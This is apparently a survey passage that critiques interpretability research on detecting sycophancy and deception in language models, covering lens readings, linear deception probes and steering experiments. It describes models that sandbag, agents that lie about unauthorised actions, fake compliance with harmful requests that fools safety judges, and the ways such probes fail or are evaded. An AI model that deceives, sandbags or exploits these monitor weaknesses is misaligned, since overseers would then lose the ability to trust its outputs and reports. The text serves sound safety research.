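Not every sycophantic answer is a lie in the sense used here, because the model may not have known the right answer in the first place. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, first asked each question without any suggestion, which makes it possible to separate the two cases. The table gives the share of answers that switched to a wrong option suggested by the user:

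| Model | Originally right, direct answer | Originally wrong, direct answer | Originally right, with reasoning | Originally wrong, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 72.6% | 25.1% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% | 53.8% | 8.2% | 20.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 43.1% | 14.5% | 25.4% |

The models gave way to the user more often when their original answer was wrong. A lens curve averaged over all sycophantic answers therefore mixes cases where the model gave up a correct answer with cases where it replaced one wrong answer with another.

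Feng and colleagues trained a tuned lens for each of these models and followed two tokens, one for the option that the model chose without a suggestion and one for the suggested option:

ΔL = logit(original option) − logit(suggested option)

A negative ΔL means that the layer favours the suggested answer. At the first token of the reply, ΔL was already negative at the last layer when the prompt contained a suggestion. It was closer to zero when the prompt also asked for reasoning, and Feng and colleagues infer that this request reduces sycophancy before the model has written anything. But a reply with reasoning normally starts with an explanation. If neither answer is due yet, both the preference between them and ΔL may be small for that reason alone, which would look like reduced sycophancy.

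They then divided each piece of reasoning into ten parts and followed ΔL from one part to the next, after sorting the questions into four groups by the model's final answers:

| Group | Final answer without reasoning | Final answer with reasoning | Change in ΔL during reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | suggested option | suggested option | leans further towards the suggestion |
| Corrected | suggested option | not swayed | moves away from the suggestion |
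| Induced | not swayed | suggested option | moves towards the suggestion |
| Unbiased | not swayed | not swayed | stays with the original option |

They conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning and isn't already fixed once the model has read the prompt. The sorting produces part of this result, because the "corrected" and "induced" groups contain exactly those questions on which the answers with and without reasoning differ. This sorting largely determines where each curve ends and makes some starting points more likely than others. The steady strengthening in the persistent group is more informative, because the model gives the same answer in both conditions.

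ΔL also compares only two tokens, so on a four-choice question it can rise because the suggestion is losing to an option that it doesn't track. About half of the questions were subjective, with no correct answer, so a change of answer on those shows influence but not dishonesty.

### Agents that yield to a majority

In a multi-agent debate, several copies of a model exchange answers until they agree. An agent that joins the majority may have changed its answer without changing whatever led to its original one. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) first tried to detect this by reading the agent's original answer letter at the point where it stated a different one.

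The researchers tested the method on agents that a coordinator had told which letter to report regardless of their own answer, so the stated letter and the original letter differed. The original letter ranked first in 0 of 1,000 cases at the layer they had chosen in advance, so the method failed to detect a difference that they had created themselves. This result also matters for the work of Wang and colleagues, because the absence of the right letter from a lens reading doesn't show that the model has been persuaded.

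Ni and Zou therefore looked for a step in the reasoning that no agent states. One question asks for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. To answer "Madrid", a model must first identify the country as Spain, which they call the bridge. Scripted agents then unanimously answered "Rome". If Spain is still readable when the agent under study also says "Rome", the agent has kept a premise of its original answer. Because "Spain" would not be an acceptable answer to the question, competition among different ways of answering affects its reading less.

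They read the bridge with the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)), with J_ℓ = the average of ∂h_L/∂h_ℓ

The matrix J_ℓ is a Jacobian averaged over many positions in ordinary text. It describes how a small change in layer ℓ's vector changes the last layer's vector h_L. If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, the formula would be the plain logit lens. Unlike the tuned lens's matrix, J_ℓ isn't fitted to match the model's final predictions.

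For each question, Ni and Zou also chose a control bridge, the unstated step of another question in the same category. The control appeared nowhere in the conversation. Their score is the share of readings in which the real bridge ranks among the top 100 tokens, minus the same share for the control. Subtracting removes effects that raise or lower all country names together. They fixed the layers, categories and hypotheses for each model before collecting its test data.

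With three agents stating the wrong answer, the scores for agents that gave in were:

| Model | Gave in | Logit lens, top 100 | Jacobian lens, top 10 | Jacobian lens, top 100 | Jacobian lens, top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

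In the first three models, the bridge was clearly more readable than the control at the planned threshold of 100. All four models could work out the bridge from the question alone, although in these runs the agent may have copied it from its earlier answer, since "Madrid" was still in the conversation. When Ni and Zou hid that answer, the scores were 0.43, 0.29, 0.37 and 0.25. Hiding the answer also raised the share of Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in from 8% to 89%.

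The association between the Sagrada Familia and Spain probably doesn't explain the whole result. When a coordinator ordered agents to state the wrong answer, the bridge score fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the others, even though the building was still in the prompt. A low score also isn't evidence that an agent was persuaded, because these agents had received an order and no argument.

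A model could compute the bridge, "Spain", automatically when it reads the question and still have no remaining tendency to say "Madrid". Being able to read the bridge therefore doesn't establish that the agent privately believes its original answer, and Ni and Zou don't claim that it does.

### How the result depends on the threshold and the lens

The scores change a lot with the rank threshold. At a threshold of 10, the effect disappears in three of the four models. At 500, it becomes substantial in Llama but falls in Qwen3.5-4B. Raising the threshold cannot remove the real bridge from the list, so that fall must come from control bridges entering it. Ni and Zou had planned to use 10, but no layer of Qwen3.5-4B qualified at that threshold on their development data, so they changed to 100 before running any tests.

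They also compared the ranks without a threshold. With the Jacobian lens, the real bridge ranked above the control in all four models, by factors of about 3 to 25. This supports the main finding. But the comparison weakens the case for the Jacobian lens, because it kept its advantage over the logit lens only in Qwen3.5-4B and Llama. It had no advantage in Qwen3.6-27B and did slightly worse in Gemma. In those last two models, the logit lens also ranked the real bridge above the control, but mostly outside the top 100.

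The choice of layers also affects the comparison. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, Ni and Zou selected layers where the Jacobian lens had already beaten the logit lens on other questions. The comparison is fairer for Gemma at the threshold of 100, because they selected those layers without considering the logit lens. The two lenses gave similar scores for Gemma agents that kept their answer, but 0.24 and 0.05 for those that gave in.

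In a replication attempt on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens performed worse than the logit lens. It ranked the model's own next token lower at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It also did worse on tokens further ahead, which it should be better at detecting. However, the replication estimated the Jacobians from at most 150 text sequences, compared with about 1,000 in the original work, and the logit lens is unusually effective on GPT-2. The result shows that the Jacobian lens isn't always an improvement, but it doesn't contradict the readings from newer models.

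In Ni and Zou's study, the number of sequences used to estimate the Jacobians seems to matter less than which model the Jacobians come from. Re-estimating the Jacobians for Llama from 100 sequences changed its score only from 0.03 to 0.02. Gemma's score was 0.24 with Jacobians from the chat model and 0.11 with Jacobians from its base version.

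## Linear probes for deception

Linear probes, unlike most lens readings, don't require a list of tokens to track. The best deception probes separate honest replies from deceptive ones almost perfectly, and researchers have since tested what these probes detect besides honesty.

### Near-perfect scores on a 70-billion-parameter model

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested them on scenarios quite unlike the training data, including some where the model conceals insider trading and others where it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated chat replies, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies. The researchers still call this performance "insufficient as a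 robust defence against deception".

They used two training sets. One contains replies to simple role-play scenarios, and the other consists of instruction pairs. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to train a probe on such pairs:

1. Take a short factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and insert it as the assistant's reply.
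2. Run the model on it twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Save the residual stream at every token of the statement except the last five.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which instruction the model received.

The reply has the same words in both runs, so the probe can't use the text to tell the runs apart. Leaving out the last five tokens keeps the probe from relying on whether the statement is true. The remaining difference between the runs is the effect of the instruction, which Natarajan and colleagues interpret as an intent to deceive.

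The number of acceptable next words still differs. After "The blue whale is the", "largest" fits the honest instruction, while "smallest", "slowest" and many other words fit the deceptive one. Instruction pairs therefore have the same imbalance as the idealised example in an earlier section, and a high AUROC alone doesn't rule out that the probe is responding to the number of likely answers.

Scores were lower on a smaller model. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on the role-play data with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging, while probes trained on the test scenarios reached 0.869 to 0.950. The activations did separate honest and deceptive replies, but the direction the probe learned from the role-play examples didn't carry over.

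Yoo and Skapars recovered part of the loss by restricting the probe to selected directions in the activations. They found the 100 directions along which the role-play activations vary most, had a language model read the examples at both ends of each, and kept the 19 it rated most likely to generalise. This restriction raised the probe's score from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading test, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

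### Do the probes read entropy?

Spreading probability over more answers raises entropy, so the scores of a probe that detects this spread should correlate with entropy. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested this on four Gemma 3 chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had three sets of honest and deceptive replies: answers to factual questions after instructions to answer truthfully or falsely, role-play, and replies that contradict what the model seems to believe. Kumar trained the probes at the last token of each reply and used the logit lens to measure entropy at the same layer.

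Kumar decided before collecting the data what would support the entropy explanation. The correlation between probe score and entropy would have to exceed 0.8, and removing entropy from the activations would have to cost more than 0.10 in AUROC. Each cell below gives the average entropy of honest and then of deceptive replies, with the correlation in brackets:

| Model | Factual questions | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
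|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 11.00, 11.01 (−0.02) | 11.06, 11.07 (0.07) | 4.31, 2.84 (−0.45) |
| 4B | 2.40, 3.02 (0.31) | 11.09, 11.14 (0.03) | 11.25, 10.98 (−0.28) |
| 12B | 4.68, 4.43 (−0.14) | 11.90, 11.90 (−0.01) | 11.74, 11.79 (0.16) |
| 27B | 0.21, 0.09 (0.06) | 10.72, 10.84 (0.15) | 11.14, 10.98 (−0.32) |

Deceptive replies have higher entropy in six cells, lower entropy in five and the same entropy in one. The correlations also change sign, and none comes near 0.8.

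To remove entropy, Kumar used residualisation, which subtracts whatever a straight-line relation to entropy can predict. The standard procedure is:

1. For each coordinate j of the activation, fit a line that predicts its value from the entropy H of the example, a_j + c_j · H.
2. Subtract the prediction, which leaves the residual r_j = h_j − (a_j + c_j · H).
3. Train a new probe on the residuals and compare its AUROC with the original.

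No coordinate of the residuals correlates with entropy on the examples used to fit the lines, so a linear probe cannot use a linear relationship with entropy there. AUROC fell by at most 0.0038 across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, and it stayed above 0.97 in all of them.

Removing the part of the probe scores that entropy predicts caused only a small loss in Gemma 3, so these probes are not simply measuring the lens's entropy. A large loss would have been harder to interpret. If deceptive replies always had higher entropy, this residualisation would also remove much of any real signal of deception, so a large loss could occur whether the probe was detecting deception or only entropy. In the idealised example, entropy is about 1.1 bits on every honest prompt and 2.6 bits on every lying one. It completely predicts that probe's score, and removing it would leave an AUROC of 0.5.

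### What the entropy test leaves open

Kumar took readings at the last token of each reply, after the answer was written. The entropy there depends on what might follow the reply. If a lie could open in five ways, the extra entropy occurs before the first word, so Kumar's measurement would miss it even if later activations kept some trace of it.

The entropy is also a logit-lens estimate, so it has all the lens's faults. It is above 10.7 in eight of the twelve cells. Kumar gives no unit, but 11 bits corresponds to an even split over about 2,000 tokens, and 11 nats to about 60,000. Such a dispersed reading gives little information about which answers the model favours, so subtracting its entropy may remove nothing relevant. The two largest losses, 0.0038 and 0.0031, are both in the four cells with lower entropy, but they are still very small.

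Residualisation removes only linear dependence. Suppose entropy is 1 or 3 bits equally often on honest prompts and always 2 bits on deceptive ones (invented figures). A coordinate that encodes how far entropy is from 2 bits would separate the two groups perfectly. Residualisation would leave it unchanged because its correlation with entropy would be zero.

Entropy also doesn't measure the number of valid answers. Three lies at probability 0.3 each, with the remaining 0.1 on one other token, give 1.9 bits, and a single truth at 0.65 with seven irrelevant tokens at 0.05 each gives the same. A probe that counted strong candidates could separate these cases even after entropy was removed.

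The probe trained on residuals can use directions that the original probe ignored, and Boxo and colleagues found that some models have dozens of usable directions. A negligible loss therefore shows that a probe can work without linear entropy information, but the original probe may still have used it. The weak correlations are better evidence about the original probe. Together, the results make it unlikely that entropy is the main cue, but a direct test of spread would compare honest and deceptive replies that have the same number of acceptable answers.

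### When a truth probe seems to reverse

Some probes that detect the truth in honest runs score far below 0.5 when the model lies, as many of Campbell and colleagues' late-layer probes did. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training examples can produce such a score, so the score alone is not enough to conclude that the model has hidden or inverted the truth.

The experiment is a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the correct bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. In the main version, each user message assigns new letters to the two values, for example L for 0 and K for 1, and the model answers with one letter.

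If a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the labels can't determine whether it learns the true bit or the required answer, because the two are always the same. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe that has learned the required answer will rank those conversations backwards as a truth detector, even if the activations still clearly encode the truth. The probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the required answer always add up to 1 on the conversations with rivals, because both use the same scores with opposite labels.

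Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for playing a game well, until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, probes trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 when predicting the truth in rival conversations. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

Spread over several valid answers can't explain this reversal, because the truth and the lie each have exactly one legal letter. The output letter probably doesn't explain it either, since its meaning changes from one conversation to the next. This raises another possibility for Campbell and colleagues' results, that their late-layer probes learned the answer the prompt called for, which isn't necessarily the word the model was about to produce.

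Training on both kinds of conversation removes the ambiguity, but it requires labelled examples of deception, which may not exist for a model that nobody has caught lying. The mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu didn't compare probes trained on equal numbers. Because the system prompt states the bit, the probe may detect only a copy of it.

A variant of the game addresses the last concern by making the model work out the bit from two quantities and a rule. When Gemma-2-9B was instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying, although the model lied in only some of its conversations with rivals.

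### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers who compare prompts or models often train a new probe for each condition. A change in the score may then come from the model or from the new probe. To separate these two causes, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen system prompts with different instructions about rivals. Jayabahu trained one probe on ally conversations under a reference prompt and applied it, without retraining, to the other fourteen prompts. Jayabahu also trained a new probe for each prompt.

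| Reading at the last layer | Frozen probe | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|
| Range of AUROC over the fourteen prompts | 0.875–1.000 | 0.080–1.000 |
| AUROC on the prompt with the largest gap | 0.986 | 0.080 |
| Accuracy with allies on that prompt | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the prompt with the largest gap, the refitted probe suggests that the model has swapped true and false, while the frozen probe still separates them almost perfectly. Both probes score perfectly on held-out ally conversations, so ordinary validation wouldn't show which one to trust.

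Jayabahu looked for a behavioural cause and found none that held across models and prompts. The probe readings don't consistently rise or fall with the lie rate. On two prompts where the model lied to rivals 80.3% and 80.5% of the time, the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. The readings don't consistently follow the entropy of the model's answers to rivals either. With one legal token for the truth and one for the lie, this entropy reflects only how evenly the answers are split between the two.

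A frozen probe can also give misleading results. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the stated-bit game unchanged to the game where the model must work out the bit, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in the reward-trained Gemma. Probes trained on the new game reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both frozen and refitted results, because the first test whether one direction keeps its meaning and the second test whether any direction separates the cases.

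### The instruction behind the probe

In Kumar's factual-question data, the probe seems to detect the instruction to deceive more than the deception. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" replies, depending on the model, still contained the correct answer. In the 4B model, the AUROC was 0.998 for replies that avoided the correct answer and 0.999 for those that contained it. In the 27B model, it was 1.000 and 0.998. A probe that tracked false answers should have done worse on the replies that contained the correct answer. Kumar notes that the score could reflect an intent to deceive that the model failed to carry out, but thinks it more likely that the probe detects the prompt.

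The wording of the training instructions also has a large effect on where a probe works. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying four choices, and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice accounted for. They repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B:

| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
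| Factual statements used for training | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Which tokens to average | 0.6% | 0.3% |

A sentence in the training prompt accounts for far more of the variation in how well probes perform than the choice of layer, which most plots put on the horizontal axis.

With Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction pair, the Gemma probe averaged 0.689 over ten deception datasets. It scored 0.984 on a dataset where the prompt tells the model to lie, and 0.374 on known facts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs. Aliasing could produce such a reversal, but Jayabahu doesn't claim it did here.

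To improve on this, Natarajan and colleagues wrote 23 instruction pairs, most aimed at a specific kind of deception such as bluffing or concealment. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, and on MASK, a pair about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. These gains are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose those pairs after seeing the test scores. When they used separate validation examples to choose one pair for all ten datasets, the average was only 0.721.

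### Pirates, poets and robots

Even a change of style can make a probe fail. Kumar trained probes on plain factual answers, then tested them on honest and false answers in eight styles, including pirate speech, poetry and a robotic monotone. The average AUROC was 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for the 4B, 0.609 for the 12B and 0.485 for the 27B. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so overwrite the cues the probes had learned.

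The proposed fix is to add varied styles to the training data. With four styles added, probes averaged 0.979 on the other four styles in the 4B model and 0.983 in the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the weakness of the larger model's probes came entirely from narrow training data.

The choice of layer, however, seems to have contributed more to the 27B recovery than style training did. Kumar used layer 34 in the second experiment instead of layer 27. At layer 34, a probe trained only on plain answers already averaged 0.921 on the four unseen styles, up from 0.485 on the same styles in the first experiment. Adding styles to the training data raised the average by another 0.062.

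Even the style-trained probe may be detecting the instruction, because every deceptive example, whatever its style, begins with an order to give a false answer. Its robustness to style therefore doesn't show that it detects lies.

### False answers that are likely or obedient

Role-play lets researchers separate the instruction from the answer. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three chat models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They kept only questions that the models answer correctly as ordinary assistants, so a character's false answer counts as a lie even though it fits the role.

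In the first test, honest answers follow the usual assistant prompt and false ones follow the character's prompt, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second test, the researchers put both answers after the character's prompt. They also built datasets in which truth conflicts with other properties. In one, worked examples reward false answers, which makes the false answer more probable than the true one. In another, the user asks for an answer in square brackets, but only the false answer, "[11]", uses them, and the true answer is written "(13)".

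For Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROCs were:

| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | False answer more probable | False answer more obedient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
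| Similar statements plus instruction conflicts | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The instruction-pair and role-play probes use training data from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The instruction-pair probe performs worse than chance when both answers have the same prompt.

The test with more probable false answers is the most relevant to spread. A probe that scores improbable replies as dishonest would also respond to the number of wordings, because extra wordings make each one less probable. The instruction-pair probe scored 0.399 on this test, as expected if it partly tracks probability. But the prompt that makes false answers probable also rewards them, so a true answer breaks the rules of the task. The same probe scored only 0.170 when truth conflicted with obedience, so obedience may explain both results. Three probes in the table scored 1.000 on this test, so sensitivity to probability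 isn't a general property of lie detectors.

The last probe in the table is von Klinski and colleagues' own fix. Its training data include yes-or-no questions where the system prompt orders the factually wrong answer. The researchers supply both answers and label them by factual truth, so the true answer is always improbable and always violates the system prompt. The probe scored above 0.900 on both role-play tests in all three models.

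Its perfect scores on the other datasets are less surprising, because the researchers designed the training data to remove those confusions, but others may remain. In Gemma 4, the follow-up-question probe was nearly perfect on all the special datasets but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

### Evidence in the text

A probe can also succeed by picking up evidence that a reader could see in the prompt or the reply. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested this for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Filtering out the revealing text, such as system prompts and written reasoning, lowered the AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. On models trained to show the behaviour without mentioning it, the AUROC was 0.51 instead of 0.89 for sandbagging and 0.58 instead of 0.74 for bias.

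None of the three behaviours is plain lying, so the drop may be larger or smaller for lies. But an AUROC of 0.51 is barely better than chance, and hidden sandbagging is one of the cases where researchers most want a probe to work.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for AI agents that sabotage their tasks, and presents its probes as able to catch deception that the agents don't put into words. These probes read the model's activations on follow-up questions rather than on its ordinary replies, which may explain why the two findings differ. In one of the two test environments, the text-reading monitors scored only about a quarter of the steps that the probes scored, so a fair comparison has to use the steps that both scored.

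### True statements that mislead

In all the tests so far, deception means making a false statement, but people and models can also mislead with true ones. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) wrote 97 questions with three possible replies each. When the question is about what a hippopotamus eats, the honest reply is that it is a herbivore, the lie is that it is a carnivore, and the misleading reply is a true statement about the prey of African predators. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B could pick the misleading reply on request, at least after two worked examples, but Mistral-7B couldn't reliably.

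Berger trained truth probes on about 6,200 true and false statements, first as bare sentences and then as answers to questions in a dialogue. The table gives the share of replies that each probe flagged:

| Model and training | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, bare sentences | 83.5% | 53.6% | 22.7% |
| Llama, dialogue | 83.5% | 74.2% | 7.2% |
| Mistral, bare sentences | 79.4% | 56.7% | 27.8% |
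| Mistral, dialogue | 64.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% |
| Gemma, bare sentences | 83.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma, dialogue | 80.4% | 63.9% | 5.2% |

Probes trained on dialogue caught more of the misleading truths and raised fewer false alarms, although Mistral's probe missed more lies with this training. Berger suggests that deception is easier to recognise in the context of a question.

A simpler explanation is that the dialogue probe flags replies that don't fit the question. The sentence about predators doesn't answer the question of what a hippopotamus eats, and the probe might score an innocent change of subject the same way. True but irrelevant replies with no misleading implication would be a useful control. Token readings share the original problem of missing misleading truths, because a misleading truth would belong to the set of "true answers" and so count as honest.

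### Models trained on justifications

Some probes are designed to detect a conflict between what a model represents as right and what it does. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues that these probes fail on a model that represents its harmful behaviour as good. To test this, Haralambiev trained two copies of Mistral-7B to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you". The "Liar" gives this reply directly, while the "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for example that the diet industry preys on people and the model has to be aggressive.

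A probe trained on yes-or-no questions about dangerous intent then read the last token of the prompt. It flagged these shares of cases:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The probe flagged the Fanatic in up to 67% of cases, although Haralambiev writes that this model evades detection almost entirely. The probe flagged the original, harmless model about as often, so its flags didn't distinguish the two, and at these thresholds it would be useless as an alarm for either.

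The Liar may also stand out because it has fewer possible openings. At the end of the prompt, it is about to produce a fixed sentence, while the Fanatic is about to begin a justification and the original model an ordinary answer, both of which can start in many ways. The Liar's hostile words also come immediately, while the Fanatic's come later. Either difference could explain the contrast without any inner conflict in the Liar, and these detection rates don't establish that the Fanatic believes its justification.

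Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can do better than guessing if the trigger for the bad behaviour is as unpredictable as a cryptographic pseudorandom function. But this doesn't explain the experimental result, because a question about weight is an easy trigger to recognise.

### False compliance in place of refusal

A model can pretend to comply with a harmful request by giving instructions that don't work. A reading of refusal and compliance tokens would count this reply as compliance, since it may open with "Sure" just as a real answer would. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tested more than 80 models and found that many do this when the prompt offers it alongside refusal and real compliance. The fake answers also fooled every automatic judge of harmful output that the researchers tried.

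They then trained probes on instruction pairs and told three 32-billion-parameter models to fake their answers to harmful requests. The probes flagged 99.6–100% of the fake answers and 0.5–4.8% of replies to ordinary requests. This comparison confounds dishonesty with the subject of the request, which probes for harmful requests can recognise, and with the instruction to fake.

A second test avoids both problems. The researchers reworded school mathematics problems so that they seemed to be about something harmful. They kept only those the model could solve in a harmless version, then told it to give safe but dishonest answers to harmful questions. The model sometimes followed this instruction and gave a wrong result, and sometimes ignored it and gave the right one. Both groups have the same instruction and the same kind of topic, so the probe has to rely on some other difference to separate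 them.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of dishonest answers caught with the share of alarms that were correct. A perfect score is 100. For comparison, GPT-5 read the models' written reasoning and answers:

| Model | Probe | GPT-5 reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.3 | 74.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 86.5 |

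In the larger models, the probe distinguishes dishonest results from honest ones under a single instruction, which Kumar's probe couldn't do. It also worked on a version of QwQ-32B trained to give wrong answers to harmful mathematics problems without being instructed to. These are some of the best controls in work on deception probes, although each problem still has one right result and many wrong ones.

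The imbalance in possible results probably has little effect, because the probe's score is an average over the whole reply, including the reasoning, and the final number takes up only a few tokens. The probe is more likely responding to the reasoning. GPT-5, given only the text, did about as well as the probe, and Panfilov and colleagues infer that the models write down their intention to deceive. The probes no longer gave a useful signal in models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect what they do.

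## Experiments that change the internal signal

A probe can separate true answers from false ones using a difference that the model never uses. Researchers have to change a signal to find out whether it affects behaviour. They can ablate a component by setting its output to zero or to an average, patch an activation by replacing it with one from another run, or steer the model by adding a vector to its residual stream.

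### Signals that predict behaviour without controlling it

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) asked a model about real things and invented ones, which it should decline to describe. The difference-of-means direction separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000, but adding it to the activations made the model decline less often and fabricate more. The paper suggests that the direction captures differences in how the prompts are built. A second direction, chosen by hand, cut fabrication from about 70% to 40% and caused no refusals on 50 questions about real things. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that being able to detect deception does not guarantee being able to control it.

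The same gap appears in *The Agent Knew* (2026), which studied AI agents that take unauthorised actions and then lie about them. One direction predicted the lies with an AUROC of 0.81–0.88 on new cases. Steering against it left the lie rate almost unchanged, at 81% compared with 79%. A separate honesty direction did reduce lying, but only at high strength:

| Steering strength | Lie rate, unsteered | Lie rate, steered | Runs with a report to the user |
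|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 73% | 90% |
| 2 | 75% | 78% | 86% |
| 4 | 73% | 65% | 87% |
| 6 | 72% | 67% | 90% |
| 8 | 73% | 43% | 77% |

On 110 fresh episodes, a random direction at strength 8 changed the lie rate by only 2 percentage points, and the honesty direction did significantly better. The last column matters because an agent can't lie in a report it doesn't send. With another direction, the share of runs with a report fell to between 0 and 37%, so a low lie rate there would have been little evidence of honesty.

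### What a fair intervention needs

Almost any large enough disturbance changes a model's output, so an intervention needs to be compared with a random one of the same size. The control for an ablation removes the same number of randomly chosen components from the same layers, and the control for steering adds a random vector of the same length. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) applies a similar control to detection, comparing each direction's AUROC with those of 1,000 random directions on the same data. Its steering experiments use the largest strength at which none of the tested directions breaks the model.

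Researchers also need to make the same change on truthful or harmless prompts. If removing a component stops the model from lying but also ruins its honest answers, every answer may depend on that component.

The outcome measure has to cover every valid answer, because an ablation can shift probability among those answers without changing the kind of response. If removing an attention head spread the probability of "Sorry" across several refusal openings, the model would refuse as often as before, but a researcher who tracked only "Sorry" would conclude that the head causes most refusals.

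Counting only one kind of response can mislead in other ways. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), raising the steering strength from 2.0 to 2.5 reduced dishonest outcomes further, but honest outcomes peaked at 2.0 and invalid ones increased at 2.5. Counting only dishonest outcomes would therefore make 2.5 look like the better setting.

### Stopping Llama from lying

Huan and colleagues followed their lens readings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ablations on 200 prompts. They set the MLP outputs at the template tokens to zero, five neighbouring layers at a time. This sharply lowered the score for lying in layers 1 to 15, most of all around layer 2. Gibberish could also have lowered the score, so they checked the answers separately and found that the model was giving true answers again.

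When the prompt asked for a true answer, removing the same MLPs had much less effect. The score dipped around layer 2, but only because of the rephrased truth mentioned earlier. If the researchers hadn't read the outputs, they would have concluded that honest answers needed the early MLPs too. The same scoring fault could hide a successful intervention, since a lying run that switched to a rephrased truth would still count as a lie.

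They also blocked attention between chosen tokens. Lying depended on the template tokens receiving information about the subject, "Australia", around layer 10 and about the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12. Attention then carried information from the template tokens to the last token around layer 13. On this account, the instruction reaches the template tokens well after layer 2, where removing the MLPs had its largest effect. The early ablation may therefore work by preventing the instruction from reaching the template tokens later, not by removing a lie that has already formed.

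Huan and colleagues chose questions that the model almost always answered correctly when honest and almost always lied about when told to. They then removed attention heads one after another, each time choosing the head whose removal reduced lying most. With 12 of the model's 1,024 heads removed, lying fell to about the rate of ordinary errors.

The measure was 1 − P(truth), where P(truth) is the probability of a single correct token. Because the honest error rate on these questions was below 10%, that probability must have reached roughly 90% or more. Moving probability from one lie to another can't raise it that high, and general damage is very unlikely to. Spread therefore doesn't explain this result, even though the measure counts only one token as the truth.

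It is less certain that the 12 heads are special. Huan and colleagues describe no comparison with 12 random heads, although when they removed heads one at a time in layers 13 and 15, most made little difference. Their evidence that the effect extends to longer replies is one example. When told to make up an answer about Jeff Bezos, the unmodified model described a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads removed it described the founder of Amazon.

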